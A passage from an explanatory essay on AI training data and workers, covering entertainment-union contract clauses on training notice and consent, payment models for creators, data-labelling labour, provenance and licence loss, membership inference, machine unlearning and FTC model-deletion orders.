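| Writers (2026) | No | To the guild, for some paid licences | Yes, on request | None required |
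| Directors (2026) | None reported | None reported apart from the meeting | Yes, if studios license material | Open to bargaining |
| Commercials (2025) | Yes, from the union | Implied by the request for consent | Yes, before agreeing | Whatever the union negotiates |
| Games (2025) | Only for identifiable replicas | Report on replica use | No training-specific right reported | Minimum rates for many replicas, none reported for training itself |

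The studios' agreement with the writers, as WGA (2026) sets it out, requires notice only when all of the following are true:

- the studio has granted a licence to a company with which it is not affiliated;
- the licence pays the studio;
- its purpose is to train a generative AI system to create new outputs;
- that system is public-facing and commercially available.

The writers' guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any", under a confidentiality agreement. The actors' clause is nearly identical. The directors' clause may go slightly further, because *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* reports a duty to bargain over any compensation. However, it also describes the term as consistent with what the other two unions got.

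Under these conditions, the clause does not require a studio to notify anyone when it trains its own model on the scripts it owns, gives them to a sister company, or pays an outside firm to build a model that only the studio will use. In 2024 the studio Lionsgate arranged for the AI company Runway to train a custom model on its film and television library. A deal like that would probably fall outside the clause, because the public could not use the model.

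Even if Ruth's team had had the writers' clause in its contract, her employer would not have owed the team notice either. The company paid its supplier rather than selling the supplier a licence, and it wanted the sales system for its own use.

The agreements limit what a studio's in-house model can output. If it produces a recognisable actor, the replica rules apply, and if it produces a realistic human character who isn't recognisable as any actor, the rules on Synthetics may apply. The writers' guild can also call meetings at least twice a year about how a studio uses generative AI. But a model that suggests plots or camera angles doesn't imitate anyone in particular, and these clauses give no right to payment to the people whose scripts and films it was trained on.

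Even when the clause applies, a studio has to notify the guild only once it has granted a licence. The guild may therefore be discussing a deal it can no longer change.

Copyright rulings could make the clause matter even less. On 29 October 2026 the unions for actors, writers, directors and musicians filed a joint brief supporting *The New York Times* against Microsoft and OpenAI, saying that developers had trained models on their members' work without consent. If the courts decide that such training is fair use, developers will need fewer licences and studios will seldom have to give notice. If they decide it is not, studios will have valuable training licences to sell, and the unions will have the right to ask about them.

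The commercials contract, by contrast, bars advertisers from training a generative system on performances given under it, or letting anyone else do so, "without consent of the Union". The rule also covers performances from before 2025, which matters because most archives are older than the technology. Under this clause, an actor cannot authorise training on her old commercials without the union, or stop it if the union agrees. When SAG-AFTRA announced the deal, it said only that nobody could use performers' data for training "without consent", which a reader might have taken to mean the performer's own.

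An advertiser can also weaken that veto by transferring a commercial to another company, because the advertiser is then no longer responsible for complying with the training rule. The union's summary describes a transfer form that binds the new owner to the AI terms when a replica is involved. But the union would have to pursue the new owner, which could be smaller and harder to find. The film studios accepted a stricter rule for the replicas they sell.

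### Refusing a scan

An actor can refuse a replica, but the producer can then give the part to someone else, as SAG-AFTRA confirms in its guidance on the 2023 contract. The union adds that producers had always been able to make scanning a condition of the job, but used to be less open about it. The agents' summary of the 2026 terms mentions no change.

The contract has therefore done more to make an actor's consent informed than to make it free. Actors should now know about a scan before they arrive on set. By Nozick's test, a producer who asks for consent before hiring is making an offer, but if every producer asks, an actor can decline only by leaving the profession.

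Under the commercials contract, an advertiser should make reasonable efforts to ask for an actor's consent 48 hours ahead. If it first asks on the day and the actor refuses in good faith, it can end the job but must pay for that day. A late request is therefore a threat, because the actor already has the job and can lose it by refusing. The day's pay compensates for some of that loss, but it does not replace the fees the actor would have earned each time the commercial ran.

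The games contract handles later uses better. For most future games, an employer cannot get consent when it first hires a performer and must negotiate for it later. By then the performer has the current job and cannot lose it by refusing, though the employer can still decide not to hire them again.

In December 2025 Equity, the British actors' union, asked its members in film and television whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win better AI terms from producers. Turnout was 75 per cent, and 99 per cent of those who voted said they would. A producer can easily replace one actor who refuses, but not a whole cast. But the ballot was only indicative, so it did not give members the legal protection that a formal vote for industrial action provides.

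### Whether notice is worth having

A union leader quoted after the actors' vote called the 2026 terms "in the vanguard of what any industry wants to achieve". That is a fair claim about replicas, because actors have minimum prices, limits on use during strikes and an arbitrator who can award damages, while Meta's employees had to rely on a petition. The contracts also help people whom data-protection law leaves out, since payments into a shared health plan benefit members whether or not anyone trained a system on their work.

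A few unions outside entertainment have won protection of that broader kind. The Culinary Union's 2023 contracts with large Las Vegas casino companies provide severance pay of $2,000 per year of service if technology eliminates a worker's job. Such a clause would have covered Ruth and her unrecorded colleague equally, and neither would have had to prove whose calls the supplier used.

Critics can fairly reply that notice protects little without payment or a veto. A studio that has sold a licence can meet the writers' guild and change nothing, and the confidentiality agreement may prevent the guild from telling its members what it learned. Notice still gives the guild evidence, which workers often lack, and the guild could use it to argue that its contract or the law forbids the training. The guild would also know what such licences sell for when it next bargains over a share of the money.

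The critics have the better case on training. The actors' strongest terms protect people whom an audience can recognise, and audiences wouldn't recognise most of the people who make a film. A studio can replace a writer or an editor with a system that imitates nobody, and it can train that system in-house without triggering the duty to give notice. The writers, actors and directors also all signed four-year contracts. Writers usually sign for three years, and the studios had asked them for five. The unions' next scheduled chance to win payment or a veto is therefore in 2030, and a studio that began training on its archive in 2026 could have a working system long before then.

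## Whether payment makes replacement acceptable

The actors, writers and directors who failed to win payment for training will presumably ask for it again in 2030. It helps to settle what the money is for before asking how much would be fair, because the same sum can be generous for one purpose and far too small for another.

Ruth's company could have *bought permission* by paying her to agree before it used her calls. It could have *shared the gains* by giving her part of what the system earned, or *repaired a loss* by making up some of the wages she lost when it cut her team. These amounts are largely unrelated. Her 12 calls were easy to replace, so permission might have been worth £50 to the company. The gains include the wages of 18 people, and her loss depends on how long she takes to find another job.

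The three payments also go to different people. Nobody needed permission from Ruth's colleague whose calls went unused, and that colleague contributed nothing to the gains but lost the same job. Money paid afterwards cannot buy permission, though it can settle a claim, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion did for writers whose books had been pirated.

### Fees, royalties and shares

Who bears the risk depends on how the company calculates the payment. Suppose Ruth's company expects the system to handle 50,000 calls a year and bring in £100,000. It lets her choose between £1,000 upfront, 2p for every call the system handles, and 1 per cent of the system's income.

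| What happens | One-off fee | Fee per use | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company scraps the system after six months | £1,000 | £500 | £500 |
| The system runs for five years as planned | £1,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| It runs for five years but brings in half as much per call | £1,000 | £5,000 | £2,500 |

With the one-off fee, the company risks paying for a system that fails and Ruth risks selling too cheaply. The other two shift the risk of failure to her, and the share of revenue also exposes her to the company's pricing and bookkeeping. But they have one large advantage for her, which is that they pay most when the system succeeds, and that is also when she is most likely to lose her job.

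Advertisers can pay an actor for each commercial in which the actor's replica appears, but a general model draws on all its training data at once, so nobody can tell which answers used a particular book. Developers therefore tend to pay fixed sums. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that the publisher HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title, split equally with the author, and that independent musicians got between €0.30 and €2 a track. Of the 24 major deals they examined, only seven paid the original creators. Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde*, for example, get 25 per cent of the licensing revenue because their union had the leverage to demand it.

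The best-known revenue share is the Contributor Fund at the stock-photo company Shutterstock. Under terms dated October 2024, contributors receive on average 20 per cent of what the company earns from licensing datasets, divided according to how much of each person's content a dataset contains. Shutterstock keeps a record of the images it has used, but contributors' earnings pages do not list them. The fund pays out every three to six months, according to TurboSquid's *What are Shutterstock datasets / data deals?*

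Individual payments have been tiny. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) describes figures collected by the photographer Robert Kneschke, which show a median payment of $0.0069 per image. At that rate, a photographer with 1,000 images would have received $6.90. Even so, Shutterstock says only about 1 per cent of contributors have opted out of data deals. This is weak evidence that the other 99 per cent approve. The company includes everyone who does not opt out, and a photographer who refuses loses the payment without stopping the AI from being sold.

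### How payment can cost creators their sales

Creators who are paid for training data may not be better protected than creators who aren't. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, present a model in which payment raises creators' income but takes away their customers.

A platform sells the work of two creators, and also sells images from an AI that it trains on both. Call them Helen, whose work has the higher quality $q_H$, and Lucy, whose work has the lower quality $q_L$. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with Lucy's style at 0 and Helen's at 1. The platform charges one price $P$ for either woman's photographs and another, $P_{AI}$, for AI images. A customer whose taste lies at $x$ compares

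$$U_L = q_L - P - x, \qquad U_H = q_H - P - (1 - x), \qquad U_{AI} = q_{AI} - P_{AI} - \kappa$$

and buys whichever is worth most, or nothing if all three are below zero. A photograph loses value the further it is from the customer's taste. An AI image can match any taste exactly, but costs the customer some effort $\kappa$ in prompting. If the AI has learned from both women, $\kappa$ is zero and $q_{AI}$ is the average of their two qualities, plus whatever quality $q^{base}$ the AI had before. If one of them leaves, she takes her work with her, the AI's quality falls, and prompting becomes harder for customers whose tastes are far from the other's style.

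Each woman receives a share $\alpha$ of the revenue from her own photographs, and staying on the platform costs her $\phi$ times her quality. In the *unpaid regime*, she must allow training if she wants to sell there, and the platform keeps all the AI revenue. In the *paid regime*, she may refuse training and still sell, but those who agree split a share $\alpha$ of the AI revenue equally. With $D_j$ for the number of customers who buy from creator $j$, her income before costs when both contribute is

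$$V_j = \alpha D_j P \ \text{ (unpaid)}, \qquad V_j = \alpha \left( D_j P + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{AI} P_{AI} \right) \ \text{ (paid)}.$$

When the platform doesn't pay Lucy a share of its AI revenue, it would prefer to sell only AI images, since it keeps the whole price. It could push customers towards them by making photographs expensive, but Lucy would leave with her training data once her sales no longer covered her costs, and the platform would then earn less than it did before it had an AI. So it keeps photographs cheap enough for Lucy's sales to cover her costs. When the platform does pay her a share, that income is enough to keep her, so it no longer needs customers to buy her photographs.

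Take $q_H = 0.6$, $q_L = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\phi = 0.0375$ and $q^{base} = 0$, which meet the model's conditions. In the unpaid regime, the price of a photograph is $(q_L + s)/2$, where

$$s = \sqrt{q_L^2 - 4\phi q_L/\alpha} = \sqrt{0.16 - 0.12} = 0.2,$$

so the price is 0.3. In the paid regime it is $(3q_H + q_L)/4 = 0.55$. An AI image costs 0.5 in both. With 1,000 customers, and $100 for each unit of price, the results are:

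| | Before the AI | AI, creators unpaid | AI, creators paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | $25 | $30 | $55 |
| Lucy's sales | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| Helen's sales | 350 | 300 | 50 |
| AI images sold | none | 600 | 950 |
| Lucy's income after costs | $375 | $0 | $10,375 |
| Helen's income after costs | $2,125 | $2,250 | $11,000 |
| Platform's profit | $6,250 | $36,000 | $25,125 |
| Customers' gain beyond the price | $7,250 | $5,000 | $125 |
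| Total | $16,000 | $43,250 | $46,625 |

When Lucy is paid, she loses all her sales but earns more than she ever has. Helen gains too. The platform loses in this example, so it would pay only if a law required it. If the costs of staying were higher, it might choose to pay, because keeping creators through their sales would then be more expensive. Customers lose nearly everything they gained from buying, since photographs cost more and the platform charges each buyer exactly what an AI image is worth to them. The total across all parties still rises, because the customers who switch to AI images find that they suit them better than the photographs did.

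The paper's title could therefore mislead a reader who takes "displacement" to mean hardship. Lucy loses a protection that was worth very little to her, since it left her breaking even. Anyone who cares about her income should want her to be paid, but anyone who wants people to go on taking photographs for customers has more reason to worry, particularly as the AI improves. Without payment, better AI leaves both women's sales unchanged and the platform takes the extra money. With payment, Helen's remaining sales shrink until the AI serves everybody, and both women live on their shares.

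Those shares are generous because the model fixes them in advance at the same rate as for photographs. If the platform could offer flat fees instead, then on the same numbers it could pay Lucy $1,500 and Helen $2,250, just enough to cover their costs of staying. It could then sell AI images to all 1,000 customers and keep $46,250. Both women would have lost their customers and would earn nothing after costs. Luo and colleagues leave the case where the platform chooses a separate share for AI revenue to later research, but a legislator would have to address it. A law that required payment without setting an amount might take away the creators' sales and give them almost nothing in return.

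Luo and colleagues test several variations. If customers need some effort to prompt even a fully trained AI, Lucy still sells nothing in this example until that effort costs them more than about $24, nearly half the price of an AI image. An equal split can still pay her enough to stay even if her work adds hardly anything to the AI's quality. Splitting the money by quality reduces her share from half ($11,875 before costs) to 40 per cent ($9,500), but doesn't change prices or sales. However, when a creator's work contributes very little, a split based on contribution may pay too little to keep her.

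### When the data stays behind

The unpaid regime depends on Lucy being able to take her data with her. Luo and colleagues say this assumption fits licences that need renewing and platforms that need a steady flow of new work, but they accept that permanent rights to the data would weaken her threat to take it away.

In the example, the creators would lose this protection if the platform had permanent rights to their work. The platform could keep using both women's work after they left, undercut their photographs, sell 1,000 AI images at $50 each, and keep all $50,000. The creators would have no sales and no income, and only a right to payment for continued use could help them. Most employees are in this position. Ruth's company owns its recordings and would still have them if she resigned in protest. The warning that payment removes a worker's protection therefore doesn't apply to employees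 like Ruth, who never had that protection.

The model applies only partly to stock photographers. Shutterstock introduced an opt-out in January 2023 that covers future datasets, but the company had been selling datasets since July 2021. The model also has only two creators, so losing either one ruins the AI. Shutterstock had 615 million images in 2023, and one photographer's departure would make no difference to a system trained on them, so only a large group of photographers could make an effective threat to leave.

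The buyer may also be able to get the same knowledge elsewhere. In *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor*, Taitler, Madmon and colleagues (2025) consider a publisher facing an AI company that can hire experts to produce equivalent material. In their example, the whole market is worth 1 to whichever side wins it, and a complete set of expert material costs 0.32. If the publisher refuses to share, the AI company hires the experts, takes every customer and earns 0.68, while the publisher earns nothing.

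The publisher does better by handing over 68 per cent of its archive and paying the AI company 0.1 per unit to take it. Hiring experts is then no longer worthwhile, because too much of their writing would duplicate material the AI company already had. The publisher keeps 32 per cent of the customers and ends up with 0.252 after its payment, while the AI company ends up with 0.748. If expert material overlaps less with the archive in the model, a deal that pays the publisher can also benefit both.

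Few people will ever pay to train their replacement, but the example shows that sellers have less bargaining power when the buyer can go elsewhere. A worker can charge at most roughly what it would cost the buyer to get equally useful recordings from somebody else, and that cost doesn't depend on the value of the worker's job.

*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) proves that there is always a way for rival firms to share data that leaves all of them better off. Each firm has a product that the others' data can improve, but a call-centre worker does not, so an employer would have to compensate her in money or job security.

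### People who train systems in their own field

Experts like those in Taitler and colleagues' model exist, and they know at least most of what they are doing. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits professionals to write examples and grading standards for AI developers. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and it says that about 30,000 people work through it each week.

The pay can be excellent. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor listing that offered experienced financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to test and refine systems built to replicate their work. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports a much higher top rate. Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, did not need to be told that her work might help replace her. According to Futurism,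 she joked that "I'm training AI to take my job someday".

Knowing that much is still not enough to be informed. A writer who goes by Katya lost her work in content marketing to AI and then received an invitation from Mercor. "My job is gone because of ChatGPT," she says in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, which excerpts a long report by the journalist Josh Dzieza. She needed somewhere to live, so she applied. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the report, adds that she had to install monitoring software and signed at once. Managers called the customer "the client" and never told her whose AI she was training or what it was for. She enjoyed the work, thought it well paid, and was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

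A high hourly rate is therefore a poor guide to a year's income. The work may also run out by design because, in Longreads' summary of Dzieza's point, each job lasts only until machines can mimic it. Contractors can also lose work for other reasons. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI relies on thousands of contractors and that several lost their jobs for letting AI do the work.

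Most of the people who rate and correct AI systems earn nothing like $150 an hour. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union and an advocacy group surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The union, the Alphabet Workers Union, belongs to the Communications Workers of America. Respondents worked for 28 suppliers, including Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, the company facing privacy complaints in Europe. Their answers included:

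- a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year;
- at least three hours a week spent waiting for tasks, for 66 per cent of them, while only 30 per cent said they were paid for such time;
- no pay for the tests that qualify them for work, for 53 per cent;
- reliance on public assistance, for 25 per cent;
- a belief that they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, for 52 per cent, and their own, for 36 per cent.

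The organisers found respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The union also wants these workers as members, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole industry. The low wages are still believable, because The Nation reports that GlobalLogic's subcontracted raters, who work on Google products, earned about two-thirds of what their colleagues did after staffing agencies took a cut.

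Beliefs about replacement are not evidence that it will happen, and some respondents thought their skills were safe. But one account shows how it could happen even if the AI never becomes as good as the worker. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, said her team was reassured that its AI tool did not check all 400 of their style rules, but the rules were cut to about 200 in response.

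Confidentiality agreements can make it harder for workers to find their next job, a disadvantage that the hourly rate does not reflect. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that these agreements prevent people from describing the job in detail when they apply for another. Someone who trains a system to do their old profession may therefore have a gap on their résumé in place of their most recent experience.

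### Whether well-paid consent leaves a complaint

Katya's case is a poor test of whether payment makes replacement acceptable, because she knew too little and needed the money too badly. Suppose instead that a financial adviser with a secure job answers the Mercor listing and works 100 hours in the evenings for $15,000, and that Mercor tells her who the client is and what the system will do.

No one seems to have wronged her. If she had ignored the listing, she would have kept her job and her evenings, so by Nozick's test it was an offer rather than a threat. Nobody would think she needed other advisers' permission to put the same knowledge into a textbook, or to teach it to a junior who later took her clients. Stopping her would protect their incomes at the expense of her and of people who cannot afford an adviser and might be glad of a cheap system. If the profession is going to shrink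 whatever she does, the $15,000 will help her leave it.

The best reply is to grant all of this and consider the other advisers, who are in the same position as the nine voice actors who lost work when Ana licensed her replica. Suppose the developer hires 50 of the 10,000 advisers for $15,000 each, and the finished system reduces every adviser's income by $5,000 a year. The developer spends $750,000, and the profession loses $50 million a year. Even the 50 are worse off from the fourth year. Each was still right to accept, because the developer would otherwise have hired someone else.

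Clients may well gain more than the advisers lose, and it may well be true that no profession has a right to its customers. If so, that would justify building the system, but it would not show that the advisers had agreed to accept this loss. The 9,950 who never saw the listing gave no consent, and paying $1,000 an hour to the other 50 would do nothing for them.

So the well-paid adviser has no complaint of her own, and her colleagues' complaint isn't about the terms she got. Payment can buy permission from the people who supply data, and a fair share can let them gain from the result. But it compensates poorly for lost work, because the people who lose work are often not the people who supplied the data. Katya has a further complaint if the unnamed client was a company whose chatbot had replaced her in her previous work. Its offer would then have looked good partly because the company had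 already displaced her, and she would have been helping to improve the product that left her needing the money.

Payments for lost work have to be based on the job rather than the recording. The "Tilly tax" would have done this for actors through payments into a common fund. Accenture contractors who worked on Google's help pages won a smaller version in 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, with 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay, which leaves little time to find a new trade.

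## Tracking and withdrawing permission after training

In her letter, Ruth asks the company to stop using her calls. She has not asked for money. To comply, the company must know which calls were hers, who else has copies and what anyone has built from them. It needs *provenance*, a record of where data came from, who made it and what uses were permitted.

### Following one call

A useful record for one of Ruth's calls would list where the call came from (the company's phone system), who spoke (Ruth and a customer), the date, the permitted uses ("training and quality purposes"), the day the permission expires, and every later change to the file. People have to keep the record up to date, so a supplier that transcribes the call, for example, should add the transcript.

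Suppose the supplier had not stopped at a playbook, and had also trained a model on the call.

| Stage | What happens to the call | What tends to happen to the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | The supplier transcribes it, removes names and gives it a new file number | The link to Ruth disappears |
| Mixing | The supplier adds it to 50,000 conversations bought elsewhere | One label for the whole collection replaces the separate terms |
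| Training | The call slightly adjusts the model's parameters | No file is left to carry a label |
| Synthetic data | The model writes 100,000 new sales conversations | The supplier lists itself as their maker |
| Second model | Another client's system trains on those conversations | The client sees a dataset with no real people in it |

Removing Ruth's name during cleaning protects her privacy but also makes her calls harder to find when she wants them back. A company can avoid this by keeping a separate, secure list that matches names to file numbers.

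Most of the measured loss of licence terms happens when a dataset is used to train a model. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application on Hugging Face and GitHub. In 87,639 of them, all three carried a recognised licence. Of these, 23.9 per cent lost some category of licence terms only between dataset and model, 5.5 per cent only between model and application, and 8.1 per cent at both steps. Licences that allow almost any use survived to the application 95.1 per cent of the time, while every type that restricts use or imposes stronger conditions survived less than 7 per cent of the time. None of the 89 models trained on one image collection kept its ban on commercial use.

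Jewitt and colleagues suspect that developers who cannot meet an upstream licence's condition put their usual licence on the product instead. But dropping the upstream licence is not always a breach, because a model does not necessarily inherit the terms of its training data. Their study covers only models that declare their training data, about 7 per cent of those on Hugging Face.

### What the tools can prove

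The simplest tool is documentation. A *datasheet* describes how someone collected a dataset and what it is for, and a *model card* gives similar information about a model. Both contain what the publisher chose to write down, so they are helpful if the publisher is careful and honest.

Licence audits check some of those statements. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70 per cent of the time and had error rates above 50 per cent. Even the most permissive common licences require anyone passing on the material to include the licence text and a copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether datasets and models labelled with such licences included them. The licence text was missing from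 96.5 per cent of the datasets and 95.8 per cent of the models. Only 2.3 per cent of the datasets had both the text and the notice, compared with 74.2 per cent of applications on GitHub. The two audits measured different things, so the higher figure in the second does not mean that labelling got worse.

Even an accurate licence would not prove that the people in the data had agreed. Ruth's company could attach one to the recordings of her calls whether or not she had agreed. A licence can also be baseless. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under a label that allowed almost any use.

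*Content credentials* are signed records attached to an image, audio or video file. They list who made the file and how they edited it, and can include the maker's request not to train on it. Software can check whether anyone has altered the file since it was signed. The signature shows who made a statement, but not whether the statement is true. Many websites also strip these records when people upload files, and the records don't carry over into a trained model.

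A contributor who cannot get an answer from the developer can try a *membership test*, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better than other text. But they also predict clichés well, even in passages they have not seen. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that simple tests therefore produce many false positives.

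Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 tests of whether a model was trained on a given text, using models with public training data. They compared training texts with unused texts of similar length and wording, matching dates and quality where they could. The best tests scored 0.68, meaning they ranked a random training text above a random unused one 68 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. When the two groups differed in other ways, scores moved by as much as 0.42. A blogger who compares her old posts with ones she wrote after the model's release may therefore get an impressive result that reflects only the difference in dates.

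A test of about this quality might flag 40 per cent of the texts a developer used and 20 per cent of those it did not. If a writer checks 1,000 texts, of which the developer used 100, the test would flag 40 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900. More than four in five of the flagged texts would be false alarms. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the texts the developer used.

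*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a low average error rate does not guarantee that a test is right about any single item. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers can get a stronger signal by combining weak evidence from a whole dataset. A newspaper or union with thousands of texts therefore has a better chance of proving that its work was used than a single writer does. Most tests also need the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which ordinary chatbot users do not see. A developer with decent records could check them to find out whether a text was used.

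### Four levels of withdrawal

"Stop using my calls" could mean any of four things:

- **Stop collecting.** The company turns off the recorder, and keeps what it has.
- **Delete the record.** The company removes the audio, the transcript, the backups and any copies its suppliers hold.
- **Retire the replica or skill file.** The company stops using or selling the product that imitates the person.
- **Remove the influence from the model.** The developer changes the parameters so that the model behaves as though it had never trained on the recording.

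The company stopped collecting Ruth's calls when it dismissed her. Deleting the calls it already has is easy if it kept a provenance record, but close to guesswork otherwise. Whoever controls a product can easily retire it, but ScotRail's change of announcer did not stop ReadSpeaker from selling Iona. A skill file is even harder to recall, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep a copy.

Retiring one voice product also does not stop a general speech model from imitating the speaker from a short clip. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) describes retraining such a model so that, given a sample of a protected speaker, it reads the text in a different voice. The substitute voice should also vary, since a fixed one could be traced to the speaker. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) avoids retraining. The operator keeps numerical summaries of the voices of people who have opted out,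 and steers the model away from imitating any matching sample as it generates speech. The paper suggests that deleting a speaker's training data would probably not be enough, because the model has learned how voices vary in general. One drawback is that people who opt out have to let the operator keep a description of their voice.

### Retraining, shards and approximate unlearning

The sure way to remove a recording's influence from a model is to delete the recording and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model, this can cost too much to repeat for every request.

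Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that requires less retraining. The developer divides the data into separate *shards*, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held that person's data.

Suppose that training on recordings from 1,000 people costs $1 million, and that the cost rises in proportion to the data. With ten shards, each costs $100,000 to retrain. If $k$ people chosen at random withdraw together from a model with $m$ shards, the expected number of shards affected is roughly

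$$m\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\right)^{k}\right),$$

which for 20 people and ten shards is about 8.8.

| Withdrawals | One model | Ten shards |
|---|---|---|
| One person | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 20 people, one at a time | $20 million | $2 million |
| 20 people, handled together | $1 million | About $880,000 |

Shards therefore save a lot of retraining when the developer must act on each request promptly, but very little when it can collect requests and retrain once. This saving also depends on keeping each person's recordings in one shard. If the developer scattered 35 of Ruth's calls at random, her withdrawal alone would affect nearly all ten shards. Each small model also learns from only a tenth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. Voting works well when the answer is a category, such as "satisfied customer", but ten different drafts of a sales reply are harder to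 combine.

*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing model instead. Many methods run the training in reverse on the unwanted examples to make the model worse at predicting them, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Others train the model to answer "I don't know" when asked about those examples.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five methods of removing private information from trained models. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, trained models to memorise all these details, and then used each method to remove some of them. After one method, a model prompted for the deleted postcodes produced nonsense, as if all of them had been removed. But the researchers recovered about 97 per cent of them by restricting the output to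 letters and digits in the right places and choosing the *least* likely character each time. This worked because the method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking.

A model trained to refuse seemed to have forgotten years of birth, with an error score of 0.82 out of 1. When it had to choose among plausible years, the error fell to 0.03. One deletion method resisted these simple attacks fairly well, although a wider search still came closer to the deleted postcodes than random guessing did. Attacks could not recover the deleted details from a model retrained without them.

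The 97 per cent figure comes from the postcodes of only five invented people, which the model had learned perfectly. Recovering them also required access to the model's internal probabilities and knowledge of the format. Still, other studies also suggest that erased information can be recovered. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), "erased" knowledge stayed in a model's parameters and resurfaced after further training, even on unrelated data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists earlier studies that recovered forgotten information by rephrasing or translating the question. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports no known wide use of unlearning in publicly released language models.

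These experiments removed facts such as postcodes, which are either recoverable or not. That test doesn't apply as clearly to a sales technique that Ruth shares with her colleagues. Removing her influence could give her back control over her own recordings, but it probably wouldn't make the system any less able to do her job.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has sometimes required companies to delete models along with the data. It first did so in 2019, when it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from data the firm had illegally collected from Facebook users. In January 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained facial-recognition systems on its users' pictures. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy any models "developed in whole or in part using"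 the illegally collected data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said that the FTC should "deprive wrongdoers of technologies they build" through such collection, in remarks quoted by LexBlog.

The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletion. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, without telling the users. The FTC's settlement with OkCupid, announced on 30 March 2026, required no deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". Although the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, the company certified a week later that it had deleted the photos. It also told a member of Congress that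 it had deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that nobody knows whether models derived from the deleted ones survive elsewhere.

All these cases were about consumers, and none helped a worker whose recordings had trained a replacement. The writers in the Anthropic settlement came closer, but the company kept its models.

The Everalbum wording would be powerful for a worker, because "in part" could cover a model that used a single recording. That breadth also makes a court unlikely to apply it literally to a general model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and used one person's data among millions. An order is more realistic against a system built mainly from one team's calls. Even then, the company could rebuild the system from properly obtained recordings without having to rehire the team. Deletion would help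 the team mostly as a threat, because a company that could lose a working system has a reason to offer a better settlement.

### Whether permission must be revocable

Developers told the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, that retraining a model to erase someone's data was impractical and that filtering its output should be enough. Civil-society groups replied that a developer who cannot honour people's rights is acting unlawfully and must retrain. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that in October 2026 the regulator announced that ten developers had made or promised changes, including stronger ways to exercise data rights. The regulator also said that current training practices still make it hard to comply with the law.

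Whatever the law requires, people also disagree about whether permanent consent is consent at all. Those who think it is not can argue:

1. Consent lets someone else use a thing that is still yours.
2. While it is yours, you may change your mind about any use that has not happened yet.
3. A trained system goes on using your recording for as long as it runs.
4. You may therefore withdraw your permission at any time, and the use must then stop.

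Consent rules in medical research give some support to people who want to withdraw permission after training. A volunteer who has consented to a drug trial can still leave without giving a reason. But researchers can usually keep the results they gathered before the volunteer left. This seems closer to deleting a person's recordings and keeping the trained model than to retraining the model without them.

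Opponents of a right to withdraw argue that a permanent sale is fair if the buyer states beforehand that it is permanent. People often sell things for good, and a photographer who sells a print cannot demand it back because she has come to dislike the buyer. Being able to make a binding promise is part of being free, and it is often worth money. If any of 1,000 contributors could force a developer to spend $1 million on retraining, the developer would offer all of them less. A contributor could also threaten to withdraw just to be paid not to.

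The third premise is much more convincing for a copy of one person than for a general model. Every new sentence from a cloned voice uses the speaker's voice again, and the speaker may have to answer for what they seem to have said. A recording used to train a general model adjusted its parameters once, along with millions of others, so the speaker is more like a teacher whose former pupils still use what they learned.

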